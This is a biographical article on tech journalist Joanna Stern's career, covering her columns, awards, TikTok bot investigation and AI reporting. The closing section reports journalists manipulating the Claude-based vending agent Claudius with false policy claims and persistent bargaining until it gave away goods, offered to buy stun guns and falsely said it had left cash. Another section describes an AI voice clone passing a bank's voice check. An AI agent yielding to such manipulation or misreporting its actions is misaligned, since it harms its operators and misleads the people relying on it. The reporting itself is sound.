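# The career of Joanna Stern, technology journalist

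## Who is Joanna Stern, and how did she come to The Wall Street Journal?

Joanna Stern (born 1984) is an American journalist who tests consumer technology and explains it in writing and on video. She runs The New Things, a media company she founded in 2026, and is also chief tech analyst and contributing correspondent at NBC News. According to Axios' *NBC News partners with Joanna Stern to elevate tech coverage* (2026), she does the NBC work as an independent contractor and publishes her newsletter separately. From December 2013 to February 2026 she wrote and filmed the personal technology column of The Wall Street Journal. Her book *I Am Not a Robot*, published in May 2026, is about a year in which she handed as much of her life as she could to AI.

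### Union College and Laptop Magazine

Stern graduated in 2006 from Union College, a liberal arts college in Schenectady, New York, with a degree in political science. The college had no journalism program, so she put together her own. She told the student newspaper, Concordiensis (2021), that she arrived with no major in mind, wrote her first article for the paper in the second trimester of her first year and got "hooked on seeing my name in print." She interned for two terms at the Times Union, the daily paper in nearby Albany, and spent another term reworking Concordiensis with a professor. Her thesis was about vlogs, which were then a new kind of online video diary, and their effect on political coverage.

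Sources disagree about her position at the student paper. Union College (2021) and Concordiensis called her editor-in-chief. But in Union College's alumni profile *WSJ’s Tech Columnist*, Stern spoke of "eventually becoming co-editor-in-chief," and the college's *Emmy-award winning journalist Joanna Stern '06 to be Commencement speaker* (2025) used "co-editor." Her own wording is probably right, since the paper was still splitting the job in 2021, when the student who interviewed her signed as co-editor-in-chief.

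Stern began writing about technology at Laptop Magazine, where she reviewed notebooks and netbooks (small, cheap laptops suited mainly to web browsing and email) from makers such as Asus, Lenovo and MSI. By 2009 she was the magazine's news editor and had a weekly column, "Notebook Diva." On May 12 of that year she published *Dear Della, Sexism Doesn't Sell Laptops* in Laptop Mag, about Della, a website Dell had just launched to sell laptops to women.

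Stern opened by imagining a laptop maker's website for men. She doubted it would offer tips on streaming porn and checking sports scores, since men supposedly know how to use a laptop already. Then she went through Dell's actual tips for women, which began with tracking exercise and food intake online, followed by looking up recipes. Her best evidence was Dell's own sales copy, which used the word "productive" for the Inspiron Mini 12 on the main site but on Della offered the same machine as a way to keep up with "email, shopping and more." "Dell, is this all you think us women do with our laptops?" she asked. She credited the company with making better-looking computers, and she wanted style too, as long as power came with it.

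Stern tested no laptop for this opinion piece, but as in her later reviews, she took a sales pitch at its word, made jokes at its expense, and judged it as a customer. Linux Magazine's *Della* quoted her and named three other women who had objected to the site. Within three days, readers were arguing about it under Slashdot's *Does Dell Know What Women Want In a Laptop?* (2009), where one critic compared the campaign to an advertisement for a purse.

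### Engadget and The Verge

Stern went from Laptop Magazine to the gadget blog Engadget as reviews editor. She was still Laptop's news editor in May 2009, and by early April 2011 she was leaving Engadget for a competitor. Unless she worked for both publications at once, she spent less than two years at Engadget, though some biographies say three.

She left Engadget as part of a group. AOL, the internet company, had bought the site in 2005, and its relations with the site's editors broke down in early 2011. An internal AOL plan, "The AOL Way," leaked that winter. According to Mediaite's *Two Engadget Editors Step Down Over "Aol Way"*, AOL wanted its blogs to go from 33,000 to 55,000 stories a month, raise the share of video stories from 4 percent to 70 percent, and write with search engines in mind. Paul Miller, an Engadget editor, resigned in February over the plan, which The Next Web's *The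 AOL Way claims its first victim* (2011) described as a scheme for turning AOL into a content farm. His colleague Ross Miller also resigned. The editor-in-chief, Joshua Topolsky, and the managing editor, Nilay Patel, followed on March 12.

It is less clear how far the leaked plan explains the whole exodus. In his farewell post, Engadget's *Hello, I must be going* (2011), Topolsky blamed nobody and wrote that he wanted to take on challenges that did not fit his schedule. Sources of the technology reporter Kara Swisher, cited in Talking Biz News' *Engadget editor, ME leave tech news site* (2011), attributed the departures to long-running troubles with AOL rather than to its recent $315 million purchase of the Huffington Post, and said that Arianna Huffington had tried hard to keep Topolsky. A few weeks later, Topolsky was more specific, telling David Carr of The New York Times that Engadget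 ran on blogging software from 2003 and that he had not made a single hire since taking charge, according to Talking Biz News' *Engadget staff to launch new site* (2011).

Topolsky kept returning to the complaint about tools. In October 2011, *With The Verge, SB Nation looks beyond just gadgets* (Roberts, 2011) quoted him on the "brick wall" that he and his colleagues hit whenever they tried something new at Engadget. The AOL Way explains the February resignations well, but Topolsky's grievances were older and more practical. Stern's own motives are harder to establish because the reporters covering the move quoted Topolsky and his new employer instead of her.

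That employer was SB Nation, a network of about 300 sports blogs. VentureBeat (2011), which listed Stern among eight former Engadget staff who were joining, called the arrangement "a little odd on the surface." The link was SB Nation's chief executive, Jim Bankoff, who had been responsible for buying Engadget while at AOL. SB Nation also built its own publishing software. Digital Trends' *Former Engadget team joins SB Nation* (2011) reports that Bankoff told the Times he had seen talent go to waste when people lacked "the tools, trust or time to do their jobs."

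The new site would not be ready until the fall, so the group published on a temporary blog, This Is My Next. Talking Biz News counted 16 writers on the project when Engadget had about two dozen. Roberts reported that after five months the blog was drawing 3 million unique visitors a month with a handful of posts a day. The Verge replaced it on November 1, 2011, with a dozen of Topolsky's former Engadget colleagues on staff. The Verge and SB Nation now shared a parent company, Vox Media.

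Stern was a founding editor of The Verge who helped launch the site and created its reviews program, according to the author note in Techyes' *Joanna Stern* (2026), a copy of her biography at The Verge. An author note is close to self-description, but this one is consistent with her previous job and with Union College's account of her as a reviewer and editor there. Rebecca Blumenstein, the NBC News executive who announced Stern's appointment as chief tech analyst in 2026, has called her "a founder of The Verge." "Founding editor" is the safer term, because Stern was on the team that built the site, but Topolsky, Bankoff and another former AOL executive, Marty Moe, set up the venture.

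### ABC News

In February 2012, three months after The Verge opened, Stern left to become technology editor of ABC News, where she hosted her own video series and explained technology on the network's programs.

Television changed Stern's audience more than her subject. People who read Engadget or The Verge had gone looking for gadget news and knew the vocabulary. Most people watching a national network hadn't sought out gadget news and didn't know the terms, so she had to explain more of the basics, and do it on camera. Stern has played down the difference. In a 2026 interview with Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about the news business, she said that her aim at The Verge, ABC and the Journal alike was "to be the person who guides you through the world of technology" (excerpted in Roush, 2026, *Tech journalism for people who like fun*).

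Stern told Union College that she had started out as a writer but now found it hard to think about a story without a video. Her time at ABC probably contributed to this change in how she worked, and her next employer hired her with video in mind.

### Mossberg's column and his successors

A personal technology column is a regular newspaper column in which a journalist tests and explains devices, apps and services for the people who buy and use them. The columnist asks whether readers should buy a new phone and what will annoy them about it after a week, while a business reporter might ask whether the phone will raise its maker's profits.

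Walt Mossberg had held that job at the Journal since 1991. He joined the paper in 1970 and covered national and international affairs for 18 years before he proposed a column about computers. Other newspapers already had such columns, but the technology blogger Gruber (2017) quoted Mossberg's view that they were "written by geeks for geeks." Mossberg promised to avoid jargon without talking down to anyone, to tell readers which products were good or bad, and to explain what a new development was and whom it might suit. According to AskWoody's *Mossberg*, his first column appeared on October 17, 1991, and opened with the line "Personal computers are just too hard to use, and it isn't your fault."

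In that sentence Mossberg blamed the manufacturer instead of the user, and he continued to blame manufacturers for bad design. Rolling Stone's *A Conversation with The Wall Street Journal’s Walter Mossberg* (2000) quotes him calling a Sony music player "insulting" and cell phones "basically stupid devices." The column ran every Thursday. He later added two more, one answering readers' questions and one comparing gadgets. In 1999 he won a Gerald Loeb Award for commentary, a business journalism prize.

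Computer History Museum's *Walt Mossberg* collects tributes from Newsweek, Time and The Washington Post to Mossberg's power over what people bought. Speakers' biographies usually include such praise, so a remark by one of his competitors may be better evidence. Even the founders of The Verge, a new kind of technology site, measured themselves against newspaper columnists. Shortly before it opened, Moe showed Roberts how well known Topolsky was by holding his hand in the air and reciting three names: "Pogue. Mossberg. Topolsky." (David Pogue wrote the equivalent column at The New York Times.)

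Stern told Reis (2026), in *Joanna Stern on Leaving Legacy Media*, that she "had grown up reading Walt Mossberg" and that the Journal job "was absolutely the dream."

Mossberg's column came open because of a contract dispute over AllThingsD, the technology news site and conference business he ran with Swisher. Dow Jones, the News Corp subsidiary that publishes the Journal, owned AllThingsD, and its agreement with the pair was due to expire at the end of 2013. *AllThingsD parting ways with Dow Jones* (Primack, 2013) reported that they hired an investment bank to find outside investors while still negotiating with Dow Jones, and that the two sides could not reach a deal. On September 19, the Journal's managing editor, Gerard Baker, announced that both parties had decided not to renew, in a statement reproduced in *WSJ confirms Mossberg leaving paper* (Roush, 2013). Time reported that Baker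 called it a "mutual separation." It included the column, and Mossberg would leave the paper at the end of the year.

Not everyone thought the decision had been so mutual. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AllThingsD and the limits of the personal franchise news model* (2013) argued that Rupert Murdoch, who controlled News Corp, did not want to keep Swisher, at least at her price. On this reading, the Journal had judged that a star's franchise was worth less to it than the star believed. Its next steps fit that view, since it was going to replace Mossberg with a department. According to MediaPost's *'WSJ,' All Things Digital Part Ways* (2013), the paper planned to add 20 people to cover technology, including reviewers and visual journalists, and to launch a new online home for technology news and product reviews and a new international conference.

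Jonathan Krim, the Journal's technology editor, announced Mossberg's replacements in a staff memo on December 16, 2013, two days before Mossberg's final column for the paper (Poynter, 2013). *WSJ names Mossberg's replacements* (Roush, 2013) reproduces the memo in full. Geoffrey Fowler would be personal technology columnist and reviewer, and Stern would join him in the same role "with an emphasis on video." Krim noted that she already held a similar position at ABC. Wilson Rothman, who came from NBC News' digital operation, would edit them both, and Nathan Olivarez-Giles would write a news blog and produce for the web.

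Fowler was the inside candidate and had been a Journal reporter for 13 years, according to Adweek's *WSJ Announces Personal Tech Team*. Stern was 29 and had come up through the enthusiast press, the sort of publication Mossberg had set out to be different from, before spending nearly two years explaining gadgets to a television audience. Blumenstein, who was at the Journal then, has since written in a memo that she hired Stern "to succeed the great Walt Mossberg" (the memo appears in Roush (2026), *Stern joining NBC as chief tech analyst*). Stern did succeed Mossberg, but in December 2013 she shared the succession with Fowler, and Krim named Fowler first.

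Stern's first column and video for the Journal appeared on December 31, 2013, according to her farewell note to colleagues, which Roush (2026) reprinted in *WSJ personal tech columnist Stern is departing*. Blumenstein and Union College also date her start to 2013, though some biographies give 2014.

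## How did her column and videos work, and what did they win?

Stern came across the subject of her first Journal column, an electronic fork, almost a year before she wrote it. She photographed the fork in January 2013, while working at ABC News, at CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas. ABC News' *HapiFork* (2013), which ran with her photo, explained that a sensor timed the gap between bites and the fork vibrated if the diner took a second bite within 10 seconds of the first. The fork also connected to an iPhone app that showed how long each meal had lasted.

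Stern ate with the HapiFork herself for the column, which the Journal published on December 31, 2013. Fox News republished the opening of a Journal column on the fork without a byline, almost certainly hers. It begins with a childhood scolding, "Slow down! Don't eat so fast!", and Stern writes that the nagging has returned in the form of a $100 utensil. She promises readers that this is not a comedy sketch about late-night infomercials. She then relays the maker's claim that slowing people down helps them overeat less and lose weight, and says she has used the fork for two weeks.

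Her format is already in place here. She takes a product meant to solve an everyday problem and uses it in ordinary life. She finds a comic premise, in this case the fork as a nagging parent, so readers can understand what the device does without caring how the sensor works. Then she gives a verdict in a written column and makes a video on the same subject.

Stern wrote that the fork had faults but had "challenged me to think more about what I take from my plate." After two weeks of her own meals, she could judge whether it made her slow down, but finding out whether it helps people lose weight would take a trial with many diners and a comparison group. Fox News was less careful and titled its version "Digital fork aids weight loss by setting eating pace."

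Stern later made fun of this debut. "Few people read it. Fewer watched it," she wrote in the farewell note that Roush reprinted.

### A column and a video every week

By 2014, Stern's weekly video went up on the Journal's website on Tuesday and her column appeared on Wednesday, according to Union College. She told the college that her goal each week was to "blend good information with a creative angle and sprinkle in some humor." By then she had reviewed Android phones, iPads, many laptops, fitness bracelets and Google Glass, a small computer built into a glasses frame.

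In her farewell note, she counted over 500 columns and 400 videos. That averages roughly 42 columns and 33 videos a year over 12 years, so she can't have kept up the strict pairing of 2014 throughout.

Stern told her colleagues that a column like hers looks like a one-person show, "but it's always been a team sport." Wilson Rothman edited the first column, was about to edit the last, and by her account "shaped most of the ones in between." She also thanked colleagues for ideas, for edits, and for the legal documents that had kept her "craziest ideas possible and safe." The Journal's editor in chief, Emma Tucker, described her as a colleague on both the technology beat and the video team. Stern is the one on camera, but the credits of her prize-winning films also list producers, editors and camera operators.

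### What the jokes were for

On April 8, 2015, the Journal published Stern's video "Apple Watch: What Living With It Is Really Like." The watch was a new kind of product for Apple, and people could not learn from a list of features whether they would still want it on their wrist at the end of the day, so Stern lived with one and filmed the result. Rupert Murdoch, whose company owns the Journal, made a cameo. Two months earlier, in "How to Improve Your Home Wi-Fi," she had pretended to ride a router shaped like a spaceship.

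The humor served a different purpose in each video. Viewers of the first were probably already curious about the watch, and the comedy kept the review from turning into an advertisement or a lecture. Home Wi-Fi is a duller subject. Almost everyone with an internet connection could use advice about it, but few people would watch ten minutes of it for pleasure. A woman riding a flying router gives viewers a reason to keep watching until the useful part.

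Stern did short interviews with the chief executives of technology companies for "In the Elevator With …," a series whose title plays on the elevator pitch. The companies' products included food delivery, flying cars and vacuum cleaners, according to Union College's *Joanna's Stern's '06 'E-ternal' gets Wall Street Journal's first Emmy*. In December 2016 she shared the byline on a column about pet gadgets with her dog, Browser.

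Stern sometimes used a joke to make her argument. On May 18, 2023, before Apple had shown its first headset to the public, she published "An Apple Headset Is Coming. Can It Be More Than a Nerd Helmet?" The technology blogger Elmer-DeWitt (2023) made the nickname the subject of a headline, *WSJ's Joanna Stern has a new nickname for the Apple headset (video)*. The nickname is a good one because it raises an ordinary buyer's question about whether anyone but an enthusiast would wear such a thing. But Stern coined it before she could have tested the product, and people can keep repeating a funny label after the evidence no longer supports it. The Journal later used the nickname in a podcast episode called "Apple Bets Big on 'Nerd Helmets.'"

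### The iPhone thefts

Stern's most consequential consumer reporting at the Journal was an investigation, with her colleague Nicole Nguyen, into thieves who learned people's iPhone passcodes and then stole the phones. Thieves across the United States were using the phones and passcodes to empty victims' bank accounts and collect their personal information, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Inside an iPhone Heist*, a podcast episode about the investigation. They also used a little-known setting to lock the owners out of their Apple accounts.

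In December 2023, Stern visited a high-security prison in Minnesota to interview Aaron Johnson, a 26-year-old inmate whom she called a prolific iPhone thief. He agreed to explain his methods on camera, saying he wanted to "try to help people." The guards made Stern leave her phone in a locker, which she admitted was no great hardship. "I came to find out how he'd steal it," she wrote. Gruber called the video "excellent" and quoted the opening of the column.

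Surprisingly little of the format changed with the subject. The column still has an everyday object, a problem with it, a comic situation and a matching video, but a thief's account replaces Stern's own trial. Johnson had committed the crime many times, so his account is good evidence of how it works, though poor evidence of how common it is, and he may have had reasons to present himself well. Stern did not rely on him alone, because she had been investigating the thefts for more than a year by the time of the podcast.

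Apple then made security changes meant to protect users from these thefts, and the Journal reported on them. How much credit the Journal deserves is uncertain, since Apple's customers were losing money through their phones and the company had its own reasons to act. Still, the Journal's reporting had described a specific weakness in the phones, and Apple changed them.

### *E-ternal*

In December 2020 the Journal released *E-ternal: A Tech Quest to 'Live' Forever*, a documentary in which Stern looks at technologies for preserving a person's memories after death. The Verge's *Go watch this WSJ documentary about living on digitally after you die* (2020) described its subject as what it means to pass on a digital legacy.

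One of the people Stern interviews is Lucy, a young woman with a medical condition who uses a wheelchair and a feeding tube. Lucy is keenly aware that she is creating a digital record that will outlive her. Her mother, Kate, is less sure about it. Their difference matters to the film because the person who leaves a digital legacy and the person who has to live with it may not want the same thing.

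A personal technology column would normally end by telling readers whether to buy, but that advice would be of little use to Lucy and Kate. A product test can show whether a service stores a recording safely or is easy to use, but not whether a grieving parent will find comfort in the recording. A long conversation with one family is a better way to explore that question than a trial of several competing apps, even though nobody could generalize from it to other families.

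### One tester and a hundred bots

Stern's usual method has limits that skill can't remove. A reviewer generally has one copy of a device, so she can report that hers broke but not how often others do. She has a weekly deadline, so she will miss a battery that fades in its second year. Her results also reflect her own habits and her years of handling gadgets for a living. But people in her audience also use a single phone in the middle of a busy day, so a careful account of someone else doing that will often help them more than a laboratory score.

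The difficulty is greater with software that behaves differently for each user. The video app TikTok chooses what to show people partly based on what they linger on. If Stern had opened one account and described her feed, she could not have separated the algorithm's influence from that of her own taste.

Stern was part of a large team that investigated TikTok for the Journal in 2021 using more than 100 bots, or automated accounts. The reporters programmed each bot to pause on particular kinds of content, according to the judges' comments in *2021 Award Winners*, published by the American journalism association Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE). The bots gathered hundreds of thousands of videos and thumbnail images, which the team sorted with machine learning and image classification. Because the reporters had chosen each account's interests in advance, they could see how the algorithm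 responded to them. They found that it could lead users, including teenagers, into a seemingly endless run of videos about sex, drugs and depression.

A bot that pauses only for one subject has a narrower viewing pattern than most teenagers, so the experiment was better at showing where the algorithm could take someone than how many real users ended up there. It was still far stronger evidence about the app than any columnist's week of using it would have been.

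The team still used some of the methods of popular journalism to present the project. According to the Online News Association's *Inside TikTok’s Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*, it included an interactive graphics feature, a series of data visualizations and a 13-minute video. The association named it a finalist for its investigative data journalism award for large newsrooms.

### Awards

Stern has shared in four major awards for her work at the Journal, and each of them names other people too.

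| Year | Award | Category | Work | Credited team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Gerald Loeb Award | Video | "Joanna Stern's Videos" | Joanna Stern, Drew Evans |
| 2021 | News & Documentary Emmy | Outstanding Science, Technology or Environmental Coverage | *E-ternal: A Tech Quest to 'Live' Forever* | Anthony Galloway, Ben Weltman, Erica Matson, Joanna Stern, Michael Ray, Maya Tippett, Mariam Dwedar |
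| 2021 | Philip Meyer Award | First place | "How TikTok Figures You Out" | Joanna Stern, Rob Barry, Jason French, Frank Matt, Georgia Wells and John West, with Yoan Cart, Dave Cole, Robert Libetti, Maureen Linke, William Mata, Darnell Stalworth, Christopher S. Stewart and Kenny Wassus |
| 2022 | Gerald Loeb Award | Explanatory | "Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm" | Joanna Stern, Rob Barry, Jason French, Frank Matt, Georgia Wells and John West, with Tawnell D. Hobbs, Julie Jargon and Yoree Koh |

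Stern's first Loeb is more closely tied to her weekly work. The winning entry included the Apple Watch and Wi-Fi videos, though UCLA Anderson (2016), the business school that runs the awards, listed it only under its collective title. The second, the TikTok win, was for a quite different kind of journalism. UCLA Anderson's *Lifetime Achievement Award presented to Michelle Singletary of The Washington Post* (2022) confirms that Stern was one of the nine winners, and Roush's *NY Times, WSJ both take home three Loeb Awards* (2022) gives the category.

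The Emmy was the Journal's first. NATAS (2021), the television academy that gives the News & Documentary Emmys, credited Stern as correspondent, Galloway as senior executive producer, Weltman as executive producer and Matson as producer. Ray and Tippett edited the film and Dwedar shot it. Although *E-ternal* is a documentary, it won in a category for news coverage. NATAS lists the film's competitors as two CNN programs about pandemics, two Vice reports on locusts and an oil spill, and a Vox video about a glacier. NATAS presented the news awards on September 28, 2021 (*42nd Annual News and Documentary Emmy® Awards Announced*, 2021).

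The author biography on ElevenReader, a reading app, also calls Stern a "Pulitzer finalist," which is harder to confirm. This probably refers to the 2020 prize for investigative reporting, for which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* credits the "Staff of The Wall Street Journal" for an investigation of Amazon. The Journal had found 4,152 items on the site that federal agencies had declared unsafe, that had deceptive labels or that regulators had banned. Alexandra Berzon, Shane Shifflett and Justin Scheck wrote that story. Stern may well have contributed to the project, since shopping safely on Amazon is an obvious subject for a personal technology columnist, but a staff credit doesn't show that she did. An earlier biography at Aspen Ideas, written after her second Loeb, lists both Loebs and the Emmy but no Pulitzer honor. Unless the Journal or the Pulitzer board names her, the claim can mean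 at most that she belonged to a staff that was a finalist, and even that is unconfirmed.

The author biography also calls her one of the "most-watched voices in consumer tech," without giving any figures. The Journal's YouTube following doesn't measure her own audience, because the paper also made many videos without her. In the year of *E-ternal*, NATAS also nominated *31 Days in March*, a Journal documentary about the pandemic and American business whose credited team of ten did not include Stern.

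## How did AI come to dominate her reporting?

The University of North Texas archived Stern's Journal author page in January 2021. The page's ten latest items included pieces on webcams, Apple's new laptops, internet-connected face masks and what happens to people's online accounts after they die. None was mainly about AI, though one column discussed social media algorithms.

Four years later the mix was very different. Prowly's media database lists eleven of her Journal items from around the turn of 2025, and six are plainly about AI. She reviewed the AI features in an iPhone update, compared three chatbots (programs that hold a conversation in text or speech) as office assistants, and spent a day alone in the woods with talking chatbots from four companies strapped to a tripod. The other three AI items were about the companies, including one on a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive,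 Dario Amodei, that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027.

Two short lists can't show a year-by-year trend, and the second covers an unusually busy stretch of AI news, when OpenAI announced a $500 billion computing plan and the Chinese company DeepSeek was in the headlines. Stern was also still writing about smart glasses, unwanted political texts and the mystery drones over her house in New Jersey. But AI had also begun to appear in her device coverage. In June 2025 she interviewed two Apple executives after the company's annual developer conference. Elmer-DeWitt (2025), in *With John Gruber out of favor, Apple execs did their post-WWDC interview*, highlighted their denial that Apple had faked a demonstration of its voice assistant, Siri, the year before.

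AI arguably dominated Stern's reporting for roughly her last year at the Journal, but not in 2023, when her biggest project was the investigation of iPhone thefts.

### The AI clone

In late April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stern tried to get software to do her job for a day. She used AI clones, synthetic copies of a person's voice or filmed likeness, and ChatGPT wrote some of their lines.

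Stern used two companies to clone herself, according to her article *I Cloned Myself With AI. She Fooled My Bank and My Family* (2023). For the video avatar, she recorded about 30 minutes of video and nearly two hours of audio in a studio for Synthesia, which sells talking avatars to businesses for uses such as compliance training. The avatar took a few weeks to arrive and cost $1,000 a year plus a monthly subscription. For the voice clone, her producer, Kenny Wassus, uploaded about 90 minutes of her speech from old videos to ElevenLabs, whose software produced a copy in under two minutes. ElevenLabs' prices started at $5 a month.

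The Wall Street Journal's companion video, *I Challenged My AI Clone to Replace Me for 24 Hours* (2023), divides the day into four challenges: phone calls, a TikTok, her bank's voice check and video calls.

The voice did well on the phone, at least at first. Stern's sister said it sounded just like her but noticed that it never paused for breath. When Stern used it to ask her father for his Social Security number, he became suspicious only because it sounded like a recording. She also used the voice in a phone interview with Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, and judged it a convincing stand-in.

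The video avatar was weaker. ChatGPT wrote a TikTok script about an iPhone tip in Stern's style, and the avatar delivered it without hand gestures or much facial expression. It also said "TikTok fam," a phrase Stern wrote that she would not use herself. The avatar could pass for her in short sentences but not in longer ones, and some TikTok viewers quickly realized it was fake. Colleagues on Google Meet could easily tell because of its perfect posture and lack of wit.

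The bank result got the most attention. When the ElevenLabs voice called Chase, Stern's credit card company, the automated system recognized it as Stern and connected the call to a representative. When the Journal's video intern called and did his best impression of her, the system asked for more verification, which showed that the check did reject at least one impostor. The clone had passed only an identity check at the start of the call. Chase replied that it uses voice recognition alongside other tools, and that callers must give further information before they can complete a transaction.

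"Fooled my family" is also a generous summary, since both relatives noticed something odd. A few days later, The Wall Street Journal gave its podcast episode a more careful title, *Your AI Clone Can Fool Family, Your Bank* (2023), which continues "But Not Your Video Meeting."

Stern concluded that "the potential for misuse is real." She worried most about how little prevented it. To clone a voice with ElevenLabs, she only had to click a button confirming that she had the necessary rights and would not use the result for fraud, so anyone could have done the same with recordings of her or of a president. Synthesia required her to give verbal consent on the recording. Both services let her generate death threats in her own voice. Synthesia said it had given her account the looser settings it reserves for news organizations, and that its moderators later flagged and deleted the phrases. ElevenLabs'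 co-founder, Mati Staniszewski, said the company could trace any clone to a paying customer and was building a tool to identify audio made with its software.

Those safeguards mostly work after the fact, so they are little help to a parent on the phone. When Stern asked Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, how people could recognize synthetic audio and video, he answered "good luck." She found a little hope in a plan by Adobe and more than 1,000 other organizations and individuals to attach information to media files about where they came from. She also intended to keep using the tools herself, hoping they would save her time.

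Stern's test, in which she cloned herself and called her own bank, went into a database of AI harms. OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023), an entry written by AI, classifies it as an incident because it "demonstrates direct harm through potential financial fraud." Potential fraud isn't direct harm, and nobody lost anything, so it would be more accurate to call the story a demonstration of a hazard.

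Voice cloning has become much easier since, and the column's technical details were out of date by 2026. Stern's producer needed 90 minutes of speech. The Decoder's *Scammers use 15-second clip to create AI voice clone* later reported that criminals had imitated the voice of Jay Shooster, a consumer protection lawyer, and nearly got his father to pay $30,000 in fake bail. Shooster believed they might have used 15 seconds of a television appearance. He had warned his family about such scams beforehand. Stern's column was right that the risk was growing, but one call to one bank in 2023 doesn't show how well banks' checks would work if either the clones or the checks were newer.

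### Interviews with OpenAI

Stern could test the clone herself. Her usual method was harder to apply to interviews with OpenAI's leaders, because they mostly talked about systems that nobody could test yet.

In October 2023, Stern interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, on stage at WSJ Tech Live, the Journal's conference in Laguna Beach, California. They discussed jobs, data and the "person-ness" of chatbots, according to the Journal's podcast of the interview, *A Conversation with OpenAI's Sam Altman and Mira Murati*. Much of the coverage was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI aims to build. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman dispels fears about AGI* (2023) quoted Murati describing it as a single system that could "generalise across a lot of digital domains of human work." Altman said that AGI and cheap, abundant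 energy would do more than anything else to improve the human condition over the coming decades.

Altman also conceded that "creativity has been easier for AI than people thought," a remark that gave *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) its headline. He predicted that AI would change work faster than earlier technological revolutions had, and that future jobs might be unrecognizable to people working today. In a column that OODA Loop (2023) excerpted, Stern responded by wondering how she would explain her own job to an ancient hunter-gatherer. Her best attempt was that she put words and pictures into a machine that went "clickety-clack." The comparison is a good way to get readers to take the forecast seriously, because it reminds them that most of today's jobs would baffle someone from the past, but it doesn't help them decide whether Altman was right about the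 speed.

Stern's March 2024 interview with Murati covered a narrower subject but drew a bigger reaction. OpenAI had just shown Sora, which generates video from a text description, and Stern had sent the company her own descriptions to turn into clips. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s CTO Won’t Discuss Training Data for AI Video Generator Sora* (2024), she set up her question about training data by wondering aloud whether Sora had learned what a bull in a china shop looks like from *Ferdinand*, an animated film about a bull, and showing the film next to Sora's version. She did the same with *SpongeBob*.

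Then she asked what data OpenAI had used to train Sora, and Murati said it was publicly available and licensed. Stern asked if that meant videos on YouTube, and Murati replied, "I'm actually not sure about that," according to the transcript at ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024). Murati said that videos from Facebook and Instagram might be in the data if they were publicly available, but she wasn't confident. When Stern brought up Shutterstock, a stock image company that had a deal with OpenAI, Murati declined to go into detail. After the interview, Murati confirmed that the licensed data included Shutterstock's material.

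The clip went viral "for the wrong reasons," as The Hindu put it, partly because of Murati's confused expression at the mention of YouTube. The question was also legally awkward. Fortune (2024) pointed out that George R.R. Martin and other authors, as well as The New York Times, were suing OpenAI for using their work without consent or payment. In April, Bloomberg raised the matter with YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan. He suggested asking OpenAI, then seemed to remember Stern's interview mid-sentence and said, "I guess they were asked," according to a second Fortune report (2024).

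Murati sometimes said that she didn't know and sometimes that she wouldn't say. Either answer was newsworthy from the executive in charge of the technology. But neither establishes that OpenAI trained Sora on YouTube videos, and the side-by-side clips don't either, since a model could learn to draw a cartoon bull from many sources. Stern's question, which any viewer of the clips might have asked, did put on the record that OpenAI would not give the public a proper account of Sora's training data in March 2024.

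### Neo, the humanoid housekeeper

By the fall of 2025, AI companies were selling products that could carry out tasks as well as talk. One was Neo, a humanoid robot for housework from 1X Technologies. Customers could buy one for $20,000, with delivery expected in 2026, or rent one for $499 a month with a six-month minimum. Stern tried it before orders opened at the end of October.

Stern watched Neo, 1X's humanoid housekeeping robot, take over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a refrigerator and five minutes to put a few dishes and glasses in a dishwasher, according to DroneXL (2025). Gruber's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (Daring Fireball, 2025) quotes her as saying that Neo took two minutes to fold a shirt, nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher and twisted its arm trying to dance the Macarena.

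Stern wrote that "a human puppet master" controlled Neo through a virtual reality headset. Fortune (2025) confirmed that Neo did none of the tasks in her test autonomously. It added that customers who wanted help with a complicated task, such as cleaning a bathroom, would have to let a 1X employee operate the robot and see through its cameras.

This arrangement was part of 1X's plan to improve Neo. Bernt Børnich, the company's chief executive, told Stern, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." Early customers would pay $20,000 for a machine that filmed the inside of their homes so that a later version might work without an operator. Dave Touretzky, a computer scientist who works on AI education, recommended her video to a mailing list for teachers. In *first humanoid home robot*, Touretzky (2025) called it "incredibly well done" and praised it for raising questions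 about privacy, safety and the use of remote operators.

Stern's test answered the most important question for anyone thinking of ordering a Neo that week, which was who would actually do the housework. It is nearly worthless as a measurement of the robot's AI, and she didn't present it as a good one. The times she recorded depended on Neo's hands and balance and on the skill of the person in the headset. DroneXL concluded that Neo "couldn't perform a single task autonomously," but the test shows only that it performed none autonomously for her. The times also can't predict how a Neo trained on data from customers' homes would perform.

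### The newsroom vending machine

Stern's next big test was of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. In mid-November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked whether the Journal would like a vending machine run by a version of Claude called Claudius. Anthropic had already tried one in its own office. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the instructions from that trial, which told Claude that it owned the machine, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The Journal's staff would be the first outsiders to try a newer version.

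Stern described the experiment in a December column, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in full. Andon Labs, a startup that experiments with businesses run by AI agents, built the hardware and connected the software. The AI agent, Claudius, was supposed to order stock, set prices and deal with customers on Slack, the newsroom's messaging service. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so Claudius could not directly tell what was inside. Stern loaded the shelves and logged the inventory.

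At first only a few colleagues could talk to Claudius, and it kept to its rules. Then Stern gave access to nearly 70 journalists, who bargained with it, made up stories and made false claims about company policy. One reporter, Katherine Long, kept at it for more than 140 messages until Claudius announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the data journalist who had worked with Stern on the TikTok investigation, then got it to stop charging altogether. Claudius approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and the staff got them all for free. It also offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray, cigarettes and underwear, and falsely told one employee that it had left cash for her beside the machine.

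By that point Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red. The column's headline gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars," possibly because the Journal returned the PlayStation.

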